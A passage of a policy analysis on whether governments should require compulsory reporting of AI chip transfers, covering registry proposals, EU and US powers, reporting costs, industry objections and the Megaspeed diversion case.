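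The Commission's power to question a data-centre operator is less certain. Article 38 might cover an operator, because the definition of the value chain extends to "end use" and an operator is an end user of chips. But the questions would have to help assess a risk to supply. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 H100s in Frankfurt and is waiting for 5,000 more. The Commission could reasonably ask about the delayed order, and perhaps about spare parts for the existing machines. It would struggle to justify asking for serial numbers, the names of tenants or the models they were training. In a declared crisis it would probably have no power over the operator, because the supply chain ends with packaging and a data centre produces no chips.

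Articles 30 and 32 of the proposal could also add some information. The Commission mentions data centres as a sector it might classify as "risk-prone" under Article 32. It could then require operators to assess their supply risks, find second suppliers or build up stocks, although the article doesn't oblige them to send the Commission the assessment. Under Article 30, a public body buying equipment for a government data centre could ask bidders which companies supplied the chips. The public body would give the national authority only a list of the "domestic" suppliers, with no count of the chips.

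None of this would create a record of where AI chips are or who holds them. If an operator resold 2,400 chips and the buyer smuggled them to China, the sale would not by itself trigger a report or a request, because it would not threaten Europe's supply. Even if the Commission had data about the operator, Article 50 would prevent it from using the data to enforce export controls or giving BIS the operator's individual figures.

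## The case for compulsory reporting of chip transfers

BIS can survey an industry or question a particular firm, and the European Commission may soon be able to ask companies about shortages. Neither keeps a running record of who holds advanced AI chips. Supporters of compulsory reporting want governments to build a registry to track this. Every seller would have to update it whenever chips changed hands, whether or not officials suspected wrongdoing. Some supporters mainly want to enforce export controls, while others want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development.

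### Why voluntary answers and occasional surveys might not be enough

AI chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and plug in, so a government can count them, which it can't do with copies of a trained model. Outsiders have already made some progress. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had traced only 15 per cent of the total, about 3 million chips, to specific data centres, though it was looking only for large sites. A 5 per cent error in the estimated total would be about a million chips. Supporters of a registry expect a government with the sellers'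 own records to do much better.

Only a few manufacturers would have to supply those records. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with nuclear equipment. Each of the goods that nuclear exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. A secret factory could make "ghost chips" that are missing from the records, but Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to build one whose chips were close to the state of the art. They also think existing foundries are unlikely to hide output. Inspectors could check for hidden output by fitting instruments to a foundry's machines or by looking for undeclared purchases of materials.

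Firms have good reasons not to volunteer the data. TSMC left its customers' names out of its answers to the US government in 2021, and a reseller that disclosed its customers while its rivals stayed silent might lose them. The law also gives sellers a reason not to find out where their chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS tells exporters not to avoid information deliberately, but it has to catch them doing so. If every seller had to report, none would lose business to a competitor that disclosed less.

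A compulsory survey gets answers from companies that would not respond to a voluntary one, but those answers go out of date. Sophgo placed its orders with TSMC in 2023 and 2024, so a survey at the end of 2022 would have shown none of them.

Regular reports would let officials look for odd patterns without first having a suspect. They might find a two-month-old company that had bought 2,400 chips, four supposedly unrelated buyers with one delivery address, or a data centre with more chips than its power supply could run. Such a pattern would help an agency with few inspectors decide where to send them, but it would not prove a crime, because a genuine start-up could look just as odd.

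Sastry and colleagues point out that governments already collect routine reports of this kind. A US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash, in one payment or several related ones, must report it to the IRS on Form 8300. A single H100 chip costs more than $10,000. The precedent makes a chip registry look less unusual, but it doesn't show that routine reports catch many offenders.

Inspections also depend on records. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm a site has the right chips only if they have a list of what should be there. BIS's licence and export files show what sellers have shipped to a site over time, but not what it holds today, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS already requires Data Center Validated End Users to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. These are operators it has vetted so that they can receive chips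 without a separate licence for each shipment. A registry would extend a similar duty to holders that BIS has not vetted.

### What a registry would contain

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a possible international registry of AI chips. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect diversion and decide who was liable. Foundries, packaging firms and large users such as cloud providers could help track the chips. Sastry and colleagues present the registry as one option among several, and they do not all agree on which are desirable.

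Belfield, one of those authors, proposed starting smaller. At a minimum, the United States and its allies could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They could later add a chain of custody, a paper trail that makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing. Sellers would then have a strong reason to report each sale, because they would remain responsible for the chip until they did. Belfield would check the registry by random audit. He argues that auditors would not need to visit every seller, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips that checking a sample would probably expose their diversion.

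Later proposals come from people who want the means to pause or stop AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining two sets of records. Chipmakers and foundries would report how many chips they made, their specifications and who bought them. A second database would track each chip by serial number and record its past owners, transfers, location and declared use. Software would look for contradictions, such as a chip that belonged to one laboratory but was sending usage data from another region.

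*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require governments to declare the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of their chips, give 14 days' notice of transfers, and destroy chips only under supervision. Advance notice would give officials a chance to stop a suspicious sale rather than only trace the chips afterwards.

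| Proposal | Who reports | What an entry contains | What it covers | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Producers, sellers, resellers | Each transfer | New chips for AI supercomputers, perhaps with small users exempt | Auditors; other access left open |
| Belfield | Six companies at first | Transfers and ownership, from fabrication to destruction | State-of-the-art AI chips | The United States and its allies |
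| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chipmakers and foundries, then holders | Serial number, past owners, transfers, location, declared use | Chips above a performance threshold | An international body and national regulators |
| The draft treaty | Governments | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers | Clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s | Treaty inspectors |

A size threshold would spare universities and small firms, but smugglers would know how much they could buy unnoticed. If a registry exempted purchases of up to 750 H100s, the scale used in the new US rule on remote access, the smuggler who bought 2,400 chips in Malaysia could have avoided reporting by splitting his order among four front companies. If it exempted only purchases of up to 16 chips, or two servers, he would have needed 150 companies. Officials could add up related purchases, as Form 8300 requires for cash, but they would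 first have to discover that the buyers were related.

The registry would also need a reliable way to tell one chip from another. Serial numbers on boards and servers are not enough, because someone can move a board to another machine or replace its label. Sastry and colleagues mention physically unclonable functions, which use tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a cryptographic identifier, either built into the chip or linked to its firmware, the basic software that controls it. A label would be cheaper and would work for chips already in use, but it would catch careless record-keeping more easily than a determined forger.

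Who should have access to the registry is less settled. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse it and whether it could leave out small users. A government could show buyers' names to investigators but only totals to officials who forecast shortages.

### A worked example of reconciliation

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a registry to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check that the uranium entering a plant matches what leaves it and what remains. (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates a registry as feasible in the near term.) An invented example illustrates how this would work for chips. Sellers report that they sold 100,000 advanced AI chips into a country. Data centres there report 82,000 installed, freight companies report 5,000 in transit, and recyclers report 2,000 scrapped. Officials subtract:

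100,000 − 82,000 − 5,000 − 2,000 = 11,000

The 11,000 chips were not necessarily smuggled. Some may be in a warehouse, a data centre may have sent its report late, or a seller may have counted a cancelled order. Officials would start with the sellers whose customers had reported the fewest chips. If one reseller's customers accounted for 8,000 of the 11,000, officials would ask that reseller first.

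An error of 2 per cent in the two largest numbers would be 2,000 chips in the sales figure and 1,640 in the installed figure. If both errors shift the gap in the same direction, the real gap could be as low as 7,360 or as high as 14,640. Errors of this size can't explain the whole gap of 11,000, but they could easily hide a diversion the size of the Malaysian one.

Suppose instead that sellers sold 100,000 chips, of which data centres installed 90,600, 5,000 were in transit, recyclers scrapped 2,000 and smugglers took 2,400. If sellers under-reported by 2 per cent, the official total would be 98,000, and the gap between reported sales and chips accounted for would shrink from 2,400 to 400. If they over-reported by 2 per cent, there could be a gap of 2,000 in a country with no smuggling at all.

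Officials could reduce the problem by balancing each company's accounts separately. If one reseller sold 3,000 chips and 2,400 of them disappeared, a 2 per cent error in its sales figure would hide only 60 of the missing chips.

Serial numbers would help further, because a missing sales report for one chip could no longer cancel out the disappearance of another. If sellers reported all 100,000 serial numbers and data centres left out 2 per cent of theirs by mistake, officials would have a list of 4,212 chips to look for. More than half of these, 2,400, would have been smuggled, and the other 1,812 would be safely installed. But if a data centre falsely reported the smuggled chips as installed, they would not appear on the list, and officials would need an inspection or some form of location verification to detect the false report.

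The calculation also assumes that the registry existed when the first chip arrived. A registry that began today would need owners to declare the chips they already had. Otherwise an old chip could appear in a resale report with no recorded previous owner, and officials would not know whether somebody had smuggled it or bought it before the rules changed.

### The argument from AI risk

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August, makes a separate case for tracking chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. He argues that governments should keep the option of restraining AI development in case they come to see it as an unacceptable danger, though he does not assume that they should restrain it now. He warns that they could lose that option if too much AI hardware ended up in places they didn't know about.

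Barnett wants to preserve the option of a system based on the draft treaty. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and ensure that new chips went only to those centres. Because they would need to know where the chips were, he recommends that governments identify existing stockpiles, require AI developers to report theirs, and encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them. A stockpile report shows holdings on one date, so governments would also need transfer reports, or frequent new declarations, to keep their records current.

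A registry preserves this option only if dangerous models continue to need large numbers of specialised chips. Barnett suggests that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them. He also cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the training run took the same time, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 16 after about six years at the slowest rate, or about 19 months at the fastest. A registry that ignored clusters of up to 16 H100s could then miss the training run. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small sites.

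Barnett proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, and suggests that governments might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is much more drastic than asking companies to report chip sales. Without such restrictions, a chip registry would help only temporarily, and nobody knows for how long.

The case for compulsory reporting also depends on lost chips being hard to find again, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have needed only about 3 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips is feasible, but that finding hidden ones becomes impractical as the number needed for a dangerous model falls. They considered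 only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty. Barnett is slightly more hopeful about existing hardware, classing a loss of tracking as difficult to reverse but algorithmic progress as almost impossible to undo.

Belfield argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within years or even months. On this view, a government that tracked every new chip would soon have most of the world's computing power in its records. The draft treaty rejects this reasoning because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That argument seems stronger for AI risk. An old H100 may be useless to a company whose competitors have newer chips, but it can still perform the same calculations, and better algorithms let it do more with them. If a tenth of the 3.36 million chips with small or unknown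 owners were untraceable, a registry of new chips would miss all 336,000 of them, enough for three of the larger training runs that Barnett describes if someone could bring them together.

The most contested premise is political. Barnett accepts that restraint would have to be worldwide, and that governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But both governments already agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and there is no similar agreement about advanced AI. Someone who thinks catastrophic AI risk is negligible, or who fears what governments would do with the power to stop AI, has little reason to value the option. Barnett also says that such measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much weaker assurance.

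He also admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He sees this as a reason to act early, since governments might recognize the limit only after passing it. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how complete a registry would have to be. A registry that exposed half of all smuggling would be a considerable success for export enforcement, but it might leave enough hidden chips to train the model that a worldwide halt was meant to prevent.

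### A national or an international registry

The United States could set up its own registry much sooner than countries could agree on an international one. It could begin with Nvidia and the other US chip designers. The monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 already cover some of their sales in five countries. In the invented example, a US registry could supply the figure of 100,000 chips sold. The figure of 82,000 installed would have to come from data centres abroad, and some of them might refuse to report to the US government. An international registry would receive both figures, so it could compare sellers' claims with buyers' claims.

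Belfield's allied registry falls between the two. He identifies the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as controlling the main steps in the supply chain. Their companies could report almost every advanced chip made outside China, but many of the chips go to other places, including Malaysia and Singapore. He suggests the suppliers could eventually sell only to countries that tracked their own chips. Importing countries would have a strong incentive to join, though he expects some, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the condition.

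Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an international technical body run a worldwide registry. The body would be modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It might have no power to punish governments, but it would warn national regulators, which could refuse export licences or seize unregistered chips. Countries with weak administrations would need money and technical help, and any country that stayed outside the registry would be an obvious place to send chips.

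The choice also depends on what the registry is for. If it were meant to catch smugglers who supply China, the United States would want to keep the data from the Chinese government, since a list of buyers and shipping routes would show which ones it was watching. A registry supporting an agreement to halt AI development would have to let the two countries check each other's declarations. The draft treaty is based on the assumption that each would otherwise suspect the other of hiding chips. A government could keep one registry for enforcement and share selected totals from it, but a rival that suspected cheating would probably want the underlying records.

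For now, a national or allied registry is the realistic option. The draft treaty concedes that governments don't yet have the political will for a worldwide agreement, and proposes starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. A national registry could be one of these measures if its operators recorded chips in a format that other countries could adopt.

### Whether a concentrated industry makes the burden small

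Supporters often argue that a registry would burden few companies because few make advanced AI chips. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The six companies he discusses could almost certainly cope with the reporting, since they already track equipment worth billions of dollars.

Distribution is much less concentrated. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, many of which are small and scattered around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that auditors could not feasibly follow the documents for every chip. They recommend checking a random sample, mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited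 customers.

That conclusion applies to auditors who have to collect the documents themselves. A registry would require each seller to submit its own records, leaving the government with much less work. But it would still depend on the small foreign resellers whose records auditors find hardest to obtain.

If only the six companies reported, the registry would work best for chips that Nvidia sells directly to Amazon or Microsoft, which install them in their own data centres. It would have missed the Malaysian smuggler, who bought from a reseller. The registry might have recorded Nvidia's sale to a server maker, but not any sale after that. A six-company registry would therefore be cheap largely because it would leave out the sales where diversion is most likely.

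A rough calculation suggests that the reporting burden of a fuller registry could still be manageable. If designers sell 4 million advanced chips a year, manufacturers put eight in each server, and each server changes hands three times, there would be 1.5 million server transfers. If the average sale is 50 servers, sellers would file 30,000 reports. At 14 minutes each, the time BIS estimated for a submission under its foundry rule, the reports would take 7,000 hours. If every sale were a single server, sellers would file 1.5 million reports, which would take 350,000 hours.

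At $100 an hour, even the higher figure comes to $35 million. Four million chips at $25,000 each would be worth $100 billion, so the paperwork would cost less than 0.04 per cent of their value. The burden looks small mainly because each chip is so expensive, and it would stay small if the industry had twice as many manufacturers. The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up reporting systems, which would be a greater burden for a reseller that sold twenty servers a year. It also leaves out the harm from exposing trade secrets.

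The government would also have to read the reports. If software flagged 1 per cent of them for investigation, officials would have 300 cases a year if the rule covered only large sales and 15,000 if it covered single servers. BIS has had only a handful of officers in Asia to follow up such leads. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect it to remain short of resources even if Congress approves the money. They suggest using language models to review export documents, and such models could also help with a registry. Software could match serial numbers and pick out late reports, but an official would still have to call the reseller or visit the warehouse.

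## The case against compulsory reporting

Critics of compulsory reporting argue that it would expose trade secrets, cost more than officials admit, send customers to other suppliers and give governments too much power over computing. Trade associations made most of these arguments about other measures, such as the voluntary chip questionnaire of 2021 and the 2024 proposal on computing clusters. A chip registry would collect different information from more companies, so some objections are stronger against it and others weaker.

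### Trade secrets and leaks

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the main trade body for US chipmakers, told the Commerce Department that contracts often require its members to keep customers' identities secret and that production levels are proprietary. It warned that disclosure could be "extremely damaging".

A rival could learn from a customer list whom to approach, and from order volumes how fast a cloud company plans to grow. The share of working dies is sensitive because it reveals costs. If a wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 80 dies, each working die costs $250 when half work and about $167 when three quarters do. A registry would need customers and volumes, but it could leave out prices and the share of working dies.

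A central store of such data would also attract spies. Sastry and colleagues accept this, noting that spies already target the chip supply chain and that cloud providers reveal little about the location or capacity of their large data centres. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which supports official registers of AI models, warns that a breach of detailed hardware data could leak development techniques or intensify competition between developers.

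BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies email their quarterly notifications, even though it described the information it wanted as "extremely sensitive". CCIA, a trade body for computer and internet companies, asked in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) for a more secure channel and for BIS to collect no more than it needed. It also wanted the rule to explicitly exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

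Survey answers already have that exemption, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its microelectronics survey, and BIS normally publishes only totals. Section 705 does not limit the government's own use of the answers as explicitly as the EU's proposed Chips Act 2.0 does.

Publishing only totals protects companies less well in an industry this concentrated. Suppose two foundries make all the chips of a certain kind, and a government reports that together they used 100,000 wafers. A foundry that used 10,000 can work out that its competitor used 90,000. To prevent this, officials would have to publish totals for broader categories or publish nothing.

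There is no well-known case of company answers leaking from a BIS industrial survey, but this is only mildly reassuring, since a competent spy would try to leave no trace. Hackers have targeted both BIS and its parent, the Commerce Department. The Washington Post reported in 2006 that an attack through Chinese servers had forced BIS to replace hundreds of computers, though officials said they had no evidence of lost data. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into Commerce Secretary Raimondo's email account.

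A registry could reduce the damage from a breach by storing buyers' names separately from the quantities they bought and letting investigators connect the two only for a particular case. Compulsion would also solve the contract problem, because a foundry could tell its customers that the law required the disclosure. Without compulsion, a promise of secrecy may not be enough, since TSMC left out its customers' data in 2021 even though companies could mark their answers as confidential.

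### The cost of reporting

BIS estimated that the reports it proposed in 2024 would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It expected between zero and 15 companies to cross the reporting thresholds. If 15 did, the reports would take each company an average of 333 hours a year, or about $33,000 at $100 an hour.

CCIA wrote that BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours in total "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked its members and also concluded that the estimate was too low. The estimate implies an average of at least 333 hours per company, but the Chamber treated 333 as the most BIS expected any company to spend. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

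Neither group offered its own estimate. If the true burden were ten times BIS's estimate, each of the 15 companies would pay about $333,000 a year. A cluster at the proposed threshold contained roughly 100,000 H100s, worth $2.5 billion at $25,000 per chip, so even this higher cost would be about 0.013 per cent of the hardware's value.

The deadlines could be more of a problem than the cost. A company would have had 30 days to answer BIS's detailed questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. The Chamber pointed out that the answers would have to come from engineers, model testers, business forecasters and lawyers. CCIA asked for 60 days, and for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter.

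Much of that work concerned AI models, including their safety tests and protection against theft, which reports of chip sales would not need to cover. Earlier chip questionnaires were also far shorter. *Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security's request for approval of its 2021 questionnaire, appears to allow 400 hours for 100 responses, or four hours each. The compulsory microelectronics survey took longer and, according to the bureau, went to roughly 1,000 organizations. At 14 hours each, they would have spent 14,000 hours in total, nearly three times the estimate for the 2024 proposal, but the cost would have been only about $1,400 per organization.

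Small resellers have more reason to complain than Nvidia or Microsoft. Suppose a reseller sells 20 AI servers a year at $400,000 each and earns a 5 per cent margin, or $400,000 a year in total. At 14 minutes per sale, filing the reports would take less than five hours a year. But if the reseller had to spend $40,000 on software and legal advice to set up its reporting, that would take a tenth of its margin in the first year. It could add $2,000 to the price of each server, but a large distributor could spread the same cost over thousands of servers and undercut it.

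BIS could certify that its 2024 proposal would have no significant effect on small firms because only companies with enormous computing resources could cross the thresholds. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, still worried about open-source projects, but few of them could have used 29,000 H100s for 100 days. BIS couldn't certify the same for a registry that covered resellers. Exempting small resellers would remove the burden on them, but also most of the registry's value against smuggling. A free web form with a few standard fields would be better.

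Complexity can also make the data wrong. In comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that BIS would count the same computing power several times as wafers and dies moved between countries during production. A registry that added up every transfer would have the same problem. Starting with finished chips, each with its own serial number, could avoid this but would miss diverted dies like those in the Sophgo case.

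### Loss of customers to other suppliers

SIA also made the main version of the competition objection in its 2025 comments. It argued that the AI Diffusion Rule would make the United States look like an "unreliable supplier" and drive foreign customers to other technology, even if less advanced. As evidence that alternatives were available, it cited press reports that Alibaba was promoting its AI models abroad and that Huawei had opened a data centre in Egypt.

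SIA objected to the rule's record-keeping, but SIA's forecast depended mostly on the worldwide licensing system and the limits on how much computing power each country could import. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right.

Sales figures from 2025 show no general move away from American chips. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was $57 billion, 62 per cent higher than a year earlier, although it was selling almost no data-centre chips to China. But most of the quarter's sales involved no regular report to BIS, so they are weak evidence of how buyers would react to regular reporting.

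China offers better evidence that fear of American monitoring can reduce sales. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in January 2026 they did much the same with the H200. But Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. A tracking feature in a chip is also more intrusive than a seller's report of a sale.

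The evidence elsewhere is thin. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office retracted the remarks a day later. The monthly reports that BIS now requires for some sales in Southeast Asia and Brazil began only in November 2026. None of these cases separates the effect of a reporting duty from the effects of licences, bans or Chinese industrial policy.

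Buyers who wanted to avoid American reporting would also have few other suppliers. AMD and Google's chips would face the same rules as Nvidia's. The main alternative is Huawei, and if Kessler was right that it could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, that output would equal about 1 per cent of the world stock that Epoch AI counted. This reply will weaken if Chinese production grows.

Buyers also have less to fear from a reporting requirement than from a licence requirement, because officials can refuse a licence. Under the November 2026 rule, the monthly reports let US-headquartered companies receive chips in the five countries without a licence. Reporting may therefore be the easier way for some companies to keep buying American chips, if they trust the government not to use the reports to restrict sales later.

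### Government power over computing

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) was "extremely concerned" that the US Commerce Department might use companies' answers to its questions to allocate chips among buyers. SIA argued that a sudden change in demand had caused the shortage, and that officials couldn't fix it by reallocating a limited supply.

Governments sometimes combine data collection with control over supply. Under the proposed Chips Act 2.0, for example, the European Commission could question companies during a crisis and then order some of them to serve certain customers first. According to Freshfields, a supplier would not be liable to the customers it kept waiting. The Commission could issue the order only as a last resort, and only to companies that had accepted this duty through public support or a special legal status. The US Defense Production Act contains separate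 powers to put defence orders first.

The AI Diffusion Rule went further. BIS planned to track the total computing power that companies sent to each of many countries, and to presume against further licences once a country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. SIA objected that India and Luxembourg had the same limit. India has about 2,000 times as many people. A registry would give officials much better figures for running such a system, though they could attempt it with licence records alone.

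Officials might also use the data to favour particular companies. Lawyers writing for Inside Government Contracts expected the 2024 survey to help the US government decide which AI models to buy and which capabilities to invest in. That use is legitimate, but a company that left a poor impression might lose a contract without knowing why. For the microelectronics survey, BIS promised that individual answers would not affect eligibility for government funding. A registry could have the same rule, preferably written into law, because a later administration could withdraw a promise.

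The Trump administration has already used export licences to bargain with chip companies. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The government needed no registry to make this deal because it could refuse the licences, but a registry would show officials which companies depended most on their goodwill.

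How far a registry would enable surveillance depends on what it records. An entry showing that a company owns 5,000 H100s doesn't show what the company does with them. A list of the people who rent the chips would reveal more, and a log of their computations would reveal even more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the conflict between monitoring and privacy "structural", meaning that better engineering alone can't resolve it.

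The harshest criticism concerns monitoring inside the chip. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls hardware that inspects computations a government-imposed security weakness and, at worst, a back door for watching all AI computing. It warns that such hardware could drive AI use into an underground market. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which looks for ways to make such monitoring safer, says that privacy concerns are especially serious for governments and armed forces, and that attackers might misuse the enforcement tools to disrupt legitimate work. Records of chip sales avoid most of these dangers. But Al Ramiah and colleagues would add each chip's declared use to their database, so a registry that began by recording ownership could gradually move towards surveillance.

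Sastry and colleagues propose five limits on government oversight of computing:

- It should leave out small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI.
- Officials should collect only narrowly defined information, send it over secure channels and restrict access to it.
- Governments should impose controls in advance only for harms too large to compensate afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security.
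- Regulators should review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- The law should limit what officials can demand and from whom, and provide for court review, independent inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

These limits would answer many of the objections, but the first limit is hard to reconcile with some registry proposals. Sastry and colleagues defend rules aimed at training runs that would cost at least $100 million in rented computing, far more than a university laboratory or start-up could afford. The draft treaty on superintelligence would cover hardware above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $400,000 and which many universities could own.

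Congress has addressed a similar fear of official lists in gun law. A 1986 law forbids the federal government to set up a registry of firearms or their owners by regulation. Dealers keep the sales records instead, and investigators who recover a gun can trace it from the manufacturer through the dealer to the first buyer. A similar system for AI chips would keep most of the data out of government hands, but officials would lack the totals they need to notice missing chips.

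### What trade bodies have asked for instead

Two American trade bodies, CCIA and the Chamber, accepted the basic idea of the 2024 proposal for compulsory reporting and mainly wanted fewer reports, clearer instructions and better security. CCIA suggested that a company whose cluster had not changed should only have to confirm that it was still operating. It also wanted BIS to develop the standard questionnaire through an open consultation.

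SIA was more sceptical in 2021. It called data sharing a valuable principle but saw no way the questionnaire would materially improve the department's understanding of the supply chain. It sent industry-wide statistics and left questions about individual companies to its members. The department's findings on inventories and factory capacity, published two months later, suggest SIA was too pessimistic. SIA's industry-wide statistics could not have shown whether a particular customer was hoarding chips.

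European trade bodies want monitoring to remain largely voluntary. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents digital technology companies, argued in March that governments should require reports only as a last resort, and that contracts should make supply chains more transparent. After the Commission published its proposal in June, DIGITALEUROPE repeated that monitoring should rely on voluntary, industry-led data sharing, with strong protection for commercially sensitive information. This position is close to the 2023 Act, which compels answers only in a declared crisis.

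In *Policy Recommendations for a Chips Act 2.0* (2026), SEMI Europe, a trade body for chip manufacturers and their suppliers, asked in April for regular consultation between officials and companies, with company data kept confidential. In September it called for a secure, industry-led monitoring system open to every production site in the EU. Someone outside the industry would still need to check the data, since a company might want to hide a shortage from its customers.

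In the Industry Advisory Group's *Industry Policy Blueprint for Semiconductor Sovereignty, Competitiveness and Resilience* (2026), 16 chip and technology companies complained that past EU requests for data had been few and improvised, and that nobody had explained how officials used the answers. They wanted permanent seats for industry on the European Semiconductor Board and a role in crisis monitoring. They also concluded that the 2023 Act had so far failed to anticipate shortages or give officials a deeper understanding of the supply chain. They blamed poor governance and a lack of trust rather than the voluntary system, but their conclusion doesn't help the case for leaving that system as it is.

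Voluntary information sharing is more likely to work for shortages than for smuggling, because a carmaker running out of chips may want officials to know, while a smuggler never will. DIGITALEUROPE's idea of using contracts to increase transparency could help a little with AI chips if each seller required the buyer to say where the chips would go next. Honest resellers would probably comply, but a shell company could sign the contract and ignore it.

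## The view that governments should first use the powers they have

Some officials want tighter control of AI chips but don't think the US government needs new powers to get it. They think it lacks staff, good computer systems and, above all, decisions to use the powers it has. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this position on CNBC on 13 November 2026, when asked whether Congress needed to act on export controls. "We have all the authorities that we need," he answered, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. "They just need to be implemented."

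BIS can already demand export records, survey whole industries, inspect foreign sites and put companies on the Entity List. A chip registry would send more information to the same agency. If BIS takes more than a year to act on strong suspicions about one company, it might do no better with thousands of automatic warnings about others. On this view, Congress should fund the agency and press it for decisions before requiring every reseller to file reports.

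This position is compatible with regular reporting. "Authorities" normally means laws passed by Congress, and BIS can write new rules under existing laws, as it did when it introduced monthly reports in November 2026. Someone could agree with Bessent and still want BIS to extend those reports to more countries. The people who would object to regular reporting are those who think officials should question companies only when they have a reason to suspect them.

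### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that operates data centres in Southeast Asia. It has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*. US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. No court has found that it diverted any chips.

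The official chronology comes mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), dated 17 November. The departments published it after press reports about Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive drew attention to the case.

| Date | What happened | Means used |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opened an inquiry after noticing suspicious activity | Monitoring for chip diversion |
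| May 2025 | Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed | Request for records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Nvidia's own decision |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive | End-use check |
| Later, with no date given | The Justice Department took the lead | Criminal investigation |
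| 23 November 2026 | BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | Licence requirement for all goods under US export rules |

The last entry comes from The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The article reports that BIS listed the seven companies over a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diversion. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them.

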